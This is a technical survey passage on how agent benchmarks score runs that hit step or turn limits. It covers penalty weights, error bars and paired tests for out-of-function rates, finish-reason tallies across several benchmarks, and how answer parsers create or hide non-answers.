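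Scoring capped runs as zero, without a penalty, also creates a bad incentive. If most of an agent's answers are wrong, its developer can raise the score by lowering the cap so that fewer runs finish. This is less of a problem in SV-COMP because good verifiers score well above zero. A verifier that always timed out would score zero, and Beyer and Strejček report that only entrants with a positive score can win medals.

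SimpleQA's grading would give the same label to an agent that chooses not to answer and one that returns nothing because it hit a step limit. Wei and colleagues count a reply as "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the correct answer nor contradicts it. Their examples are statements such as "I don't know", but an empty reply from a capped run also fits. This hardly matters for models that answer a question in a single reply, but agents with a step limit can produce both outcomes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete, though they don't discuss capped runs.

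Choosing to stop is also a separate skill from finishing tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks, one that they should carry out and one that they should not. No agent got more than 60% of the pairs right, and accuracy averaged 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that called for action. Even when agents could complete the version that called for action, the median agent failed to hold back on 41% of the versions that didn't. Counting capped runs as abstentions would give agents credit for holding back, which they often fail to do.

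A score for agents therefore needs a separate penalty, μ, for OOF runs. If wrong answers are worse, μ should be below the wrong-answer penalty λ, but above zero so that agents can't avoid a penalty by not answering. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, BaseShared still leads Non-Shared by about 1.1 points for Ministral. An agent that never answers would score −50, well below BaseShared's −24.6.

### Error bars for the OOF rate

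All this assumes that the differences between methods are not just due to chance. The standard error is the usual measure of how far a rate is likely to be off by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p measured on n independent runs, and as √(SE₁² + SE₂²) for the difference between two such rates.

With 6,000 runs, LLaMA's OOF rates of 1.65% and 1.83% have standard errors of 0.164 and 0.173 points. The gap of 0.18 points has a standard error of 0.24, so it could easily be chance. Ministral's rates of 4.95% and 7.43% have standard errors of 0.280 and 0.339 points. Their gap of 2.48 points has a standard error of 0.44, which makes it more than five standard errors wide, above the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance.

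But the 20 repetitions of each question aren't independent, since agents that get stuck repeating searches on a question once will probably do so again. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were separate observations.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the components for a correction. With n questions and T repetitions, the variance of an average is

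σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² is the variance between repetitions of one question. More repetitions shrink only the second term. The intraclass correlation ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) is 0 if repetitions of a question are no more alike than runs on different questions, and 1 if they always end the same way. Substituting it into the formula multiplies the simple standard error by √(1 + (T − 1)ρ), which is √(1 + 19ρ) for 20 repetitions.

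Mustahsan and colleagues found that ρ for correct answers ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a set of general tasks for AI assistants, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, as HotpotQA's do. They scored timeouts as incorrect, so they have no separate ρ for unanswered runs. The next table applies the lowest and highest GAIA values, and the extreme case of ρ = 1, to the OOF gaps.

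| OOF rates compared | Gap, in points | Simple standard error | With ρ = 0.304 | With ρ = 0.774 | With ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 1.65% and 1.83% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.07 |
| Ministral, 4.95% and 7.43% | 2.48 | 0.44 | 1.14 | 1.74 | 1.97 |

The Ministral gap is just significant at the low end of the range but not at the high end, with the cutoff at a ρ of about 0.38. The differences in wrong-answer shares are even less certain. Their simple standard error is about 0.9 points, so even before any correction, the 1.68-point rise under FullShared with LLaMA isn't clearly more than chance.

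The deviations in HotpotQA accuracy that Jeon and colleagues report are small (0.16 to 0.32 points, not split by model), which suggests that their ρ is high. If these deviations describe the spread between single repetitions of the 300 questions, ρ for accuracy is about 0.99. If they instead describe the uncertainty of the average over all 20 repetitions, which the wording also allows, ρ is between about 0.73 and 0.93. Either way, the 0.08-point accuracy gap between Non-Shared and BaseShared for Ministral is smaller than the deviations, so the two are tied on accuracy.

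OOF failures may recur less consistently across runs than correct answers do. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each agent configuration five times on each task, and in 42% of cases the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Their agents had a time limit, though, while the LRAgent tests used one random seed and a step limit, which should make the outcomes more stable. ρ for OOF runs is unknown without the OOF counts for each question.

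Even if ρ is high, meaning the agents do almost the same thing every time, the extra OOF runs show that BaseShared hits the cap more often on these 300 questions. The larger standard error applies to the claim that it would also do so on other similar questions, which is what a developer choosing a caching method would want to know.

Wiedmann and colleagues report completion rates with confidence intervals, such as 61.7% ± 2.0% on an RNA-folding task, and call for this to be standard practice. The interval's width matches what the simple formula for a proportion gives for 2,160 independent runs. The interval applies to that task and set of configurations, and doesn't measure how completion would vary on other tasks.

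### Comparing methods question by question

All five methods answered the same questions, but the calculations so far do not account for this. A paired comparison takes the difference between two methods on each question and averages the differences. If both methods get stuck on the same questions, those questions cancel out and no longer add noise. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no further runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining pairing with averaging over repetitions can detect differences several times smaller.

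A simplified version of the Ministral comparison shows how much could depend on the pairing. Non-Shared's 297 OOF runs are equivalent to about 15 questions that hit the cap in all 20 repetitions, and BaseShared's 446 are equivalent to about 22. Suppose that each question really does end the same way every time. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for such pairs, uses only the questions on which the methods differ. If a questions hit the cap only under the first method and b only under the second, it computes

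(|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

and compares the result with 3.84, the usual threshold for significance.

| Questions capped under both | Only under Non-Shared | Only under BaseShared | Test value | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 7 | 36/7 ≈ 5.14 | Yes |
| 14 | 1 | 8 | 36/9 = 4.00 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 36/17 ≈ 2.12 | No |
| 0 | 15 | 22 | 36/37 ≈ 0.97 | No |

All four rows are consistent with the same published OOF rates. The increase is probably real if BaseShared gets stuck on nearly every question that Non-Shared does and on seven more, but it could be due to chance if the two methods mostly get stuck on different questions.

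Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, variance is lowest with as many questions as possible and few repetitions of each. At ρ = 0.774, the standard error of the Ministral gap would be about 0.59 points instead of 1.74 if the 6,000 runs covered 3,000 questions twice each.

An evaluator can get error bars from the existing runs by resampling whole questions, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does for several phrasings of one question. For LRAgent, this would mean drawing 300 questions at random with replacement, keeping all 20 repetitions under both methods together each time a question is drawn, and recalculating the difference in OOF rate. The spread of that difference over several thousand such draws gives the error bar. The same draws give error bars for accuracy, wrong answers and the weighted score at any λ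 and μ. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses a table of individual items for this kind of analysis. The averages that Jeon and colleagues publish aren't enough for this analysis, but they have released their code, so others could rerun the tests and record how each question ended.

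## Benchmarks that tabulate how every run ended

An evaluator who records how each run ended can publish separate counts of runs that finished normally, hit the cap or stopped for other reasons, in addition to an OOF rate. Several benchmarks do this, and the practice is older than the term "out-of-function".

### Finish reasons in 2023 and 2024

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight environments: an operating system, a database, a knowledge graph (a large network of linked facts), a card game, lateral-thinking puzzles, a simulated household, web shopping and web browsing. They sorted the endings into five finish reasons:

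- Complete: the task ended normally, which doesn't mean that the result was right.
- Context Limit Exceeded: the record of the run outgrew the model's context window. This happened only with two old models that could take in 2,048 tokens.
- Invalid Format: the agent ignored the instructions on how to write its reply.
- Invalid Action: the format was right, but the chosen action wasn't allowed.
- Task Limit Exceeded: the agent hadn't solved the problem after the maximum number of turns, or had begun to repeat itself for many turns.

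Task Limit Exceeded is broader than OOF because its repetition clause also covers runs that get stuck. WorldBench records these separately from runs that hit the cap. The frequency of Task Limit Exceeded varied widely between environments.

| AgentBench environment | Estimated turns to solve a task | Runs ending in Task Limit Exceeded | Average score of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 5 | 8.0% | 13.0 |
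| Knowledge graph | 15 | 67.9% | 13.9 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | 25 | 82.5% | 3.5 |

The models scored about equally badly on the database and the knowledge graph, but for different reasons. Few database runs reached the limit, so most failures there must have come from wrong results or invalid output. On the knowledge graph, most runs used up their turns or got stuck.

A high rate of capped runs is weaker evidence about an agent when the task gives it no way to finish with a wrong answer, as in the puzzles. The agent has to work out the story behind a strange situation by asking a host questions, which the host answers with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". A wrong guess doesn't end the game, which continues until the agent has recovered the critical parts of the plot or the rounds run out. An agent that can't solve the puzzle therefore tends to reach the round limit. Liu and colleagues score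 the share of the plot that it has uncovered by then, so a capped run can still earn credit.

Early failures can also prevent later ones, because a run that ends on a formatting error at turn 2 cannot reach the limit. In *UniACE*, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on the same database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3% when the model could call its tools through a structured interface instead of writing its actions as text. Judging from the logs, most of the gain probably came from fewer parsing failures. A fix like this can raise the OOF rate without making the agent worse, because some runs that would have ended early will instead reach the limit.

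*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) then combined each run's ending with its verdict. It ran 11 smartphone agents on 340 tasks in English and Chinese apps and recorded whether each run ended because the agent declared the task complete, reached the maximum number of steps or hit an execution error. It reported the share of runs that reached the maximum and used the verdict to separate agents that stop too early from agents that stop too late.

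| How the run ended | Task done | Task not done |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declared completion | Success | Premature termination |
| Run reached the step limit | Overdue termination | Failure at the cap |

SPA-Bench calls a run overdue when the agent has completed the task, such as booking a hotel or setting an alarm, but fails to detect this and continues until the harness stops it. It counts overdue runs as successes and reports their rate separately. LifelongAgentBench also has runs that pass despite being stopped at the cap, but it doesn't name them or report a separate rate.

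The overdue rate is a share of the runs that reached the limit, so it can't be subtracted directly from a share of all runs. If a share m of all runs reaches the limit and a share d of those is overdue, failures at the limit make up m × (1 − d) of all runs. For example, if 40% of an agent's runs reach the limit and 25% of those are overdue, then in 10% of all runs the agent finished the task but failed to recognize that it had, and the other 30% are failures at the limit. More steps might help with the 30%, but would only add to the cost of the 10%.

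### Cap hits and false finishes in 2026

*WorldBench* has 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. The agent reads and edits spreadsheets, documents, calendars and messages for a fictional person, such as a pharmacy's stock manager in Cardiff. A run succeeds only if the final files pass every check and the agent hasn't altered any file it should have left alone. The harness grades the files even if the run hit the 30-step cap.

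The benchmark's developers also repeated the test with other caps, which shows what extra steps are worth.

| Model | Success, cap of 30 | Runs that hit the cap | Runs that the agent ended itself | Success, cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 49.2% | 10% | 88% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 17% | 79% | 39.5% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 34.6% | 25% | 68% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.1% | 34% | 58% | 26.0% |
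| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 52% | 41% | 13.7% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 10.8% | 58% | 35% | 11.9% |

Weaker models hit the cap far more often, but a higher cap hardly helped them. Llama-3.3-70B gained the most when the cap rose from 30 steps to 50, but only by 1.9 points. A third of its runs had hit the 30-step cap, so the gain was far below the maximum possible if all of them had succeeded. According to the WorldBench paper, the agents spent the additional steps on repeated inspections and unproductive edits. Raising the cap mattered more when it was low, as an increase from 10 steps to 30 had raised the same model's score from 13.2% to 24.1%.

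Models with similar success rates can also differ in how often they hit the cap. GPT-5 succeeded in 48.8% of its runs, almost the same as Gemini-3.1-Pro, but hit the cap in 17%, compared with 10% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

WorldBench's second tally sorts failed runs into five categories: wrong output, an edit to a file that should not have changed, a cap hit, a loop of malformed actions, and an execution error. Wrong output is the largest category for the stronger models, while cap hits are the largest for the smallest models, reaching 43% of failures for EuroLLM-9B.

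EuroLLM-9B hit the cap in 58% of its runs, while 43% of its failures have the cap-hit label. It failed in 89.2% of runs, so failures with that label make up 0.43 × 89.2, or about 38% of all runs. Roughly 20% of runs therefore hit the cap without getting the label. The model succeeded in only 10.8% of runs, so at least about 9% of all runs must have hit the cap, failed, and received a different label. A run full of malformed actions could fit two categories, for instance. The 43% figure therefore understates how often runs hit the cap.

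Results are similar for much stronger models using engineering software. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,301 tasks in 26 professional programs, for jobs such as designing machine parts, laying out circuit boards and modeling buildings, and tests seven models on 306 of them. The agent works through a command line in 158 of these tasks and through a graphical interface, with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, in the other 148. The limit is normally 100 turns on the command line and 200 in the graphical interface, and 50% higher for tasks that span several programs. Every run also has a five-hour time limit. The agent can end a run by declaring that it is done or that it has failed.

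Gao and colleagues assign one ending to each run with a score of zero. They set aside seven failures whose records pointed to a fault on the evaluator's side, which left 1,506:

| Ending | Failed runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent declared completion | 712 | 47.3% |
| Turn limit | 706 | 46.9% |
| Agent declared failure | 48 | 3.2% |
| Five-hour limit | 37 | 2.5% |
| Desktop closed or restarted | 3 | 0.2% |

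Agents almost never gave up. They either ran out of turns or submitted faulty work as finished, in proportions that varied by model. GPT-5.6 Sol declared completion in 87% of its failures, Claude Opus 5 in 74%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 40%. Most of Gemini's other failures hit the turn limit. For users of GPT-5.6 Sol, the main concern is inspecting the finished part, since a larger turn budget would do little to prevent faulty submissions.

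A stronger model can hit the turn limit more often than a weaker one, though. Claude Opus 5 had the best score of the seven models, 44.7 out of 100, but 32 of its runs failed at the turn limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 and had 24 such failures.

The interface also made a large difference. The turn limit ended 235 of the 655 failed runs on the command line (35.9%) and 471 of the 851 in the graphical interface (55.3%). Agents had twice as many turns in the graphical interface, but it can take dozens of clicks to do the work of one script.

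### Shares of failures and shares of runs

These percentages have failed runs as their denominator, whereas the OOF rate divides by all runs. If every capped run fails, the two are related by

share of all runs = (1 − accuracy) × share of failures.

The gap between EngiWorld's interfaces is wider when failures at the turn limit are measured as a share of all runs instead of a share of failures. Seven models made 1,106 runs on the command line and 1,036 in the graphical interface, so 21.2% of command-line runs and 45.5% of graphical runs failed at the turn limit. The graphical share of runs is more than twice the command-line share, while its share of failures is only about 1.5 times as large, because graphical runs also fail more often.

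The conversion can reverse the ranking of two agents. In this invented example, each agent attempts 100 tasks once, and every capped run is an OOF run.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 36 |
| OOF runs | 12 | 24 |
| OOF runs as a share of failures | 12/20 = 60% | 24/60 = 40% |
| OOF rate | 12/100 = 12% | 24/100 = 24% |

Agent X has more correct runs than Y, fewer wrong answers and half as many OOF runs, but a chart of failure modes would show the cap as a bigger problem for X. This is because X has so few wrong answers that capped runs make up a larger share of its failures. The same thing can happen to one agent over time. If the developer of Y corrects half of its 36 wrong answers and changes nothing else, the share of failures at the cap rises from 40% to 24/42, or 57%, while the OOF rate stays at 24%.

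The better agent can have a lower OOF rate even when OOF failures make up a larger share of its failures, as long as the ratio between the two agents' shares is smaller than the ratio between their failure rates. Y fails three times as often as X, so X has the lower OOF rate if its share is less than three times Y's.

EngiWorld contains a real but narrow case. Its runs closest to out-of-function failure are those that hit the turn limit and score zero.

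| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Failures analyzed | 221 | 254 |
| Failures at the turn limit | 137 | 155 |
| Share of failures | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| Share of all 306 runs | 44.8% | 50.7% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher than Qwen3.8 Flash. A slightly larger share of its failures happened at the turn limit, but those failures were a smaller share of all its runs than Qwen's were. DeepSeek was also slow, and the five-hour limit ended another 28 of its failed runs, while no Qwen run hit that limit. Counting both limits, DeepSeek has 165 such failures, or 53.9% of its runs, which is a higher share than Qwen's. An OOF rate covers only runs stopped by the turn limit, so it understates how often a slow model runs out of turns or time. Evaluators who set both limits should report both counts and their sum.

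A single rate for DeepSeek also doesn't show that its trouble was in the graphical interface, where it succeeded on three tasks and used an average of 200 turns per run, out of an average allowance of about 208. On the command line, it had the second-highest score of the seven models.

### Running out of steps and answering too early

Multiple-choice tasks make unanswered runs easier to count, because it is enough to check whether the agent wrote down a letter. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi et al., 2026) contains 200 four-option questions about the chemistry of water solutions. To answer one, the agent writes an input file for PHREEQC, a simulator that geochemists use, runs it, finds the relevant number in the output and writes A, B, C or D to a file. The agent has 24 steps to do this. A missing or unreadable answer counts as incorrect.

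The next table shows how each model's 200 runs ended. The wrong-answer counts are calculated from the published accuracy and the number of missing answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong answers | No readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 168 | 31 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 167 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 145 | 54 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 108 | 77 | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 108 | 75 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47 | 3 | 150 |

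GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 mostly failed by choosing a wrong letter. Specialists who reviewed the failures found that models in this middle group often confidently built a wrong simulation, or had the right number in the output and didn't use it. Gemini 3 Flash rarely gave a wrong answer, but it gave no readable answer in three quarters of its runs.

Its accuracy was 23.5% with the simulator and 38.5% when it answered directly. Zhang and colleagues traced the drop to how the agent received the simulator's output, which can't be seen from the two accuracy figures alone. In these runs, the agent got a table of contents with line numbers and had to fetch each passage before reading it. When they gave it the output itself, cut to 100,000 characters, accuracy doubled.

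| Gemini 3 Flash, 200 runs | Table of contents | Direct output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 | 94 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 8 |
| Answer in an unreadable format | 32 | 41 |
| Out of steps, no answer | 117 | 57 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 23.5% | 47.0% |
| OOF rate | 58.5% | 28.5% |
| Accuracy among answered runs | 94.0% | 92.2% |

The median run made nine calls to read a file and used all 24 steps with the table of contents, compared with two calls and 18 steps with direct output. Direct output raised the share of runs that answered from 25% to 51%, while accuracy among those runs barely changed, from 94.0% to 92.2%. The whole improvement in accuracy across all runs, from 23.5% to 47.0%, therefore came from answering more often.

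The change of interface added 52 readable answers and 47 correct ones, so about 90% of the net additional answers were right. This suggests that the questions answered only after the change weren't much harder than the rest. The questions in the 57 runs that still hit the cap may have been harder.

Capped runs lower scores especially on multiple-choice questions, where even a blind guess can be correct. Guessing in the 117 runs that ran out of steps would have added about 29 correct answers on average and raised accuracy to 38%, about the same as the model's accuracy without tools.

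An OOF rate would not count the 41 unreadable answers, because the agent did give an answer before the cap. Including them brings the unanswered runs with direct output to 98 of 200. A developer could probably recover some of the unreadable answers by fixing the answer format.

Switching to direct output didn't help every model. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gained 9.5 and 7.5 points, but GPT-5.4 lost 2.5 and the two Claude models lost half a point each, while using far more tokens. A low OOF rate under one interface or harness doesn't guarantee a low rate under another. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 of the questions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a limit of 20 turns and ten minutes. It answered 30 correctly and 10 incorrectly, ran out of turns on six, and ran out of time on four. In the researchers' harness, which allowed 24 steps, the same model had left one question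 in 200 without a readable answer.

### Endings read from a log and causes judged from it

UniACE moves seven existing benchmarks into one harness, normally with a limit of 20 steps. The harness can record that a run used its last turn without giving an answer, but explaining why requires interpretation, which UniACE assigns to a language model. The model receives the log, the error message and the grader's reasoning, then picks one of six labels and briefly justifies its choice.

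*UniACE* reports "iteration limit exceeded" at 32.4% for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The most frequent category is "reasoning deficit" for GPT-5-mini (49.2%) and "parsing failure" for DeepSeek-V3.2 (37.8%).

The denominator here is the number of labels, not the number of runs or failures. Suppose that 100 runs fail, 40 of them at the cap, and that the classifier labels all 100 "reasoning deficit" and also labels the 40 capped runs "iteration limit exceeded". The iteration limit then accounts for 40 of the 140 labels, or 28.6%, although it ended 40% of the failed runs. Multiplying the share of labels by the average number of labels per failed run gives the share of failures. If that average were 1.5 for GPT-5-mini, its 32.4% would mean that 48.6% of failures hit the limit.

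A tally of failures also leaves out runs that reach the cap and succeed. On the knowledge-graph tasks that UniACE took from AgentBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 20.0 steps, which equals the limit, and still scored 34.0%. Some of its successful runs probably reached the limit, and SPA-Bench would have counted them as overdue.

The six categories aren't equally reliable. The classifier identifies iteration limits, timeouts and context overflows mainly from explicit harness signals, so another classifier would probably agree on most of them. "Reasoning deficit" covers actions that are formally valid but don't make sense for the goal. Identifying these requires judging whether each step was promising, so a stricter judge could change the 49.2% figure substantially, even on the same runs.

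A case study in UniACE shows that the reason an agent failed can be open to interpretation even when the log records when it stopped and what it replied. The task was to name the current headmistress of the school that a certain Olympic football coach attended. Gemini-2.5-Flash tried it with the same search tools in two harnesses. In the original benchmark's harness, it stopped after 3 of 20 steps and replied "I do not know", though it needed only one more page to find the school's name. In UniACE's harness, it found the headmistress in five steps, or in eight with a different format for the search results. UniACE suggests four possible reasons for the early stop, among them that the original instructions supply "I do not know" as a fallback and include no worked example of a search in several stages. All four differ between the harnesses, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

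Runs that fail for the same reason can also end differently. An EngiWorld task on a mount for a thermal camera requires 18 files, including a log of the programs used. Gemini 3.7 Flash declared completion after 44 turns with a 478-byte log, below the 500-byte minimum. Qwen3.8 Max reached its limit of 150 turns with the log still missing. Both runs failed on the same file, but the first counts as a false finish and the second as a capped run. When Gao and colleagues asked only for the finished design and let the agents choose their own programs, both models succeeded, in 41 and 30 turns. Giving Qwen3.8 Max more turns on the original task might therefore not have addressed the cause of its failure.

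Human reviewers can also misjudge how a run ended. In PHREEQC-MCQ-200, the specialist reviewers described one typical failure of Claude Opus 4.6 as rerunning the simulator until the steps ran out, without committing to an answer. But with the table-of-contents interface, that model had no missing answers in 200 runs. In the paper's conclusion, the strongest models instead exhaust their steps after committing to an answer, which fits the absence of missing answers. The agent writes a letter to the file and keeps working until it hits the cap. Such a run isn't OOF, because an answer exists. The difference matters to a developer because an agent that has already answered needs to learn when to stop rather than how to reach an answer sooner.

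Logged endings also depend on choices. AgentBench counts repetition as reaching the limit, and WorldBench needs a rule for which label takes priority when a run fits two. SPA-Bench reads the step limit from the log, but whether a capped run was overdue depends on the verdict, which for most tasks comes from a language model that looks at screenshots. Its agreement with human graders is good but imperfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.926 on English single-app tasks and 0.884 on Chinese ones. Still, anyone with the log and the rule can repeat a count of logged endings. An evaluator who stores the ending in one column and the judged cause in another can replace the judge later without changing the OOF rate.

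## Search agents on BrowseComp-Plus: asking for an answer when the budget runs out

A harness can ask the agent for an answer before ending a run that has reached its budget cap, as *PowerBench* does. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) made a similar request to two search agents in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, and one of the agents often returned no text.

Their questions come from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that each combine several obscure clues. The benchmark includes a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents, with human labels for the ones that contain each answer. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one question, which asks for a 16th-century structure in the capital of a country that spent centuries under foreign rule. An attack destroyed the structure three years after it was completed, and it was damaged again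 in the mid-17th century. The answer is Fort Santiago, in Manila.

### Searching with the evidence already supplied

Pagadala and colleagues wanted to know what stops an agent from correcting an earlier mistake. They first recorded a wrong answer that each model had given without any documents. In half of the search runs, they put that answer back into the conversation as the model's tentative guess. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron 3 Nano, the NVIDIA model whose tool calls the server couldn't parse in AGIBenchmark. A run goes like this:

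1. The agent searches the collection. Each search lists five documents with a title and a 500-character preview.
2. The agent can open any listed document, which the harness cuts to 6,000 characters.
3. It can continue for up to 20 rounds of tool calls.
4. If it still hasn't answered, the harness offers no more tools and asks for a final answer.
5. The scorer looks for a line beginning "Exact answer:" and ignores everything else.

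The researchers tested each question in four versions. In the first, the agent searched unaided. In the second, a document containing the answer was the top result of the agent's first search, but agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of those runs. In the third, the harness gave the agent excerpts at the start that settled the question, so it didn't need to search, though it still could. In the fourth, the excerpts given at the start didn't help.

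The next table shows how the runs with decisive excerpts ended. It leaves out one run per model that stopped because of an infrastructure error. The count of 49 completed runs for Qwen3.5 is derived from the published percentages.

| | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 51 | 49 |
| Correct | 21 | 44 |
| Readable but not correct | 5 | 2 |
| No readable answer | 25 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 41.2% | 89.8% |
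| Correct share of readable answers | 80.8% | 95.7% |

In 19 of its 51 runs, Nemotron searched until the limit and then returned no answer text, even when the harness asked for an answer and offered no tools. These are OOF runs. The decisive passage was in the agent's context from the first step, so better search results would not have helped.

With the same excerpts and questions but no search tools, Nemotron gave 93 correct answers in 104 attempts (89%). Access to search therefore seems to have made it less likely to answer correctly, although the two tests also differed in other ways. In the test without tools, the excerpts were in the user's message, followed by a request to answer immediately.

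The 37% rate of empty runs at the cap comes from a small test of 51 runs on 26 selected questions, with the models' extended reasoning turned off and each call before the final one limited to 4,096 tokens. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 25% to 51%.

### Accuracy among answered runs

Pagadala and colleagues call the 81% descriptive only, because it depends on which runs produced an answer. An agent may stop and answer more readily on easy questions, so the figure may differ from the accuracy Nemotron would reach if it always answered. The excerpts also affect how often it answers, so comparing the figure between versions would mean comparing different sets of questions.

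A larger test on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions shows how misleading the figure can be. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same search tools, with limits of 128 turns and 150 minutes. They published accuracy and the share of incomplete runs, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

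| Agent | Accuracy | Incomplete runs | Wrong answers | Accuracy among answered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 9.8% | 16.1% | 82.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 16.5% | 14.3% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 1.3% | 43.5% | 55.9% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 38.0% | 9.8% | 84.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 12.8% | 49.2% | 43.6% |

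Tongyi DeepResearch ranks first in the last column but fifth in accuracy. Most of its incomplete runs overflowed the context window, so they count as unanswered but not as OOF. On the questions where it overflowed, the other five agents scored 10.5–59.0%, well below their own averages. If Tongyi had matched the best of them on its unanswered questions, its overall accuracy would have been about 52.2 + 0.38 × 59.0 = 74.6%, or 56.2% if it had matched the worst. Both are far below its 84.1% in the last column.

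Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same accuracy, but DeepSeek gives wrong answers twice as often, while Kimi leaves a sixth of the questions unanswered. Asking for a final answer would therefore affect Kimi's results much more than DeepSeek's.

### Non-answers created by the parser

Across all four versions of the test by Pagadala and colleagues, 118 of Nemotron's 203 completed runs had no readable answer. Of these runs, 106 had used all 20 rounds, 92 were empty, and 23 contained an answer line in bold type, with some runs counted more than once. The scorer did not accept the bold lines because the formatting put asterisks before "Exact answer:".

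An OOF count based on this scorer would be 106, or 52% of the completed runs. But some of the runs that reached the cap gave a bold answer. Only 12 of the 118 runs ended before the cap, so at least 11 of the 23 bold answers came from capped runs. Excluding the capped runs with bold answers leaves between 83 and 95 OOF runs, or 41–47%.

The researchers then deleted the bold markers and ran the same scorer again. In the runs with decisive excerpts, correct answers rose from 12 to 14 when the conversation left out the earlier wrong guess, and from 9 to 11 when it included the guess. Accuracy over the 51 runs rose from 41% to 49%, although the agent's output was unchanged. No comparison between versions changed direction.

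Of Qwen3.5's 199 completed runs, 50 had no readable answer, but none of these runs ended in an empty reply. In 31, the final text repeated itself, and 4 had a bold answer line. As with Nemotron, most of the runs without a readable answer (43 of 50) had used all 20 rounds, but the developer would have to fix repetitive text instead of empty replies.

A reminder to answer doesn't guarantee a readable answer either. *TRACE* (Sun, Shi and He, 2026) tested agents that use Python and database queries to work out why an advertising campaign's results changed. The harness reminds the agent to answer before its turns run out. Before any extra training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reached the turn limit in only one of 1,175 runs, but the parser could extract a decision from just 53% of the runs. The OOF rate would be below 0.1%, even though 47% of runs had no usable answer.

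Sun and colleagues didn't run the test without the reminder, so its effect is unknown. The model averaged 22 tool calls with a limit of 60 steps, so even without the reminder, few runs would probably have reached the limit. The researchers did score the same runs with two parsers, a strict one that required every field of the prescribed format and a lenient one that required only the diagnosis.

| Training of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Readable decisions | Accuracy, strict parser | Accuracy, lenient parser | Correct share of readable decisions |
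|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 14.0% | 15.9% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 68% | 31.7% | 43.4% | 64% |
| Worked examples only | 100% | 63.7% | 63.7% | 64% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 75.7% | 75.7% | 76% |

The strict parser lowers the accuracy of the model trained only with reinforcement learning by nearly 12 points, but has no effect on the two models trained on examples. With the lenient parser, that model is still 20 points behind the one trained only on examples, but the two are level when only readable decisions are counted. Much of the benefit of the examples may therefore have come from teaching the model to deliver its decision in a usable form.

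A parser can also mark correct answers wrong. In a side test by Pagadala and colleagues with a small model, the parser marked 154 of 400 responses correct without a misleading hint and none of 400 with one. Every response marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a source marker, which the prompt had requested and the parser treated as part of the answer. Once they deleted the marker, all 800 responses were scored correct, so the hint's apparent 38.5-point effect came entirely from formatting.

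The opposite error occurred in the tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues. Tongyi's overflowed runs ended with the text "No answer found.", and a program that compared wrong answers with the correct ones classified that text as a misunderstanding of the question. Storing each run's text and its reason for ending separately would prevent this mistake.

A model answering the final request can lose credit for a formatting error that a run still within its budget could have corrected. *PowerBench* normally gives a model one chance to correct a badly formatted answer, but it gives none after the budget has run out.

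### Abstention and non-completion

Pagadala and colleagues recommend reporting corrected answers, abstentions and non-completion separately, each as a share of all runs. When a run doesn't complete, they suggest recording whether the agent reached the round limit or the token limit, returned unreadable output or encountered a tool error.

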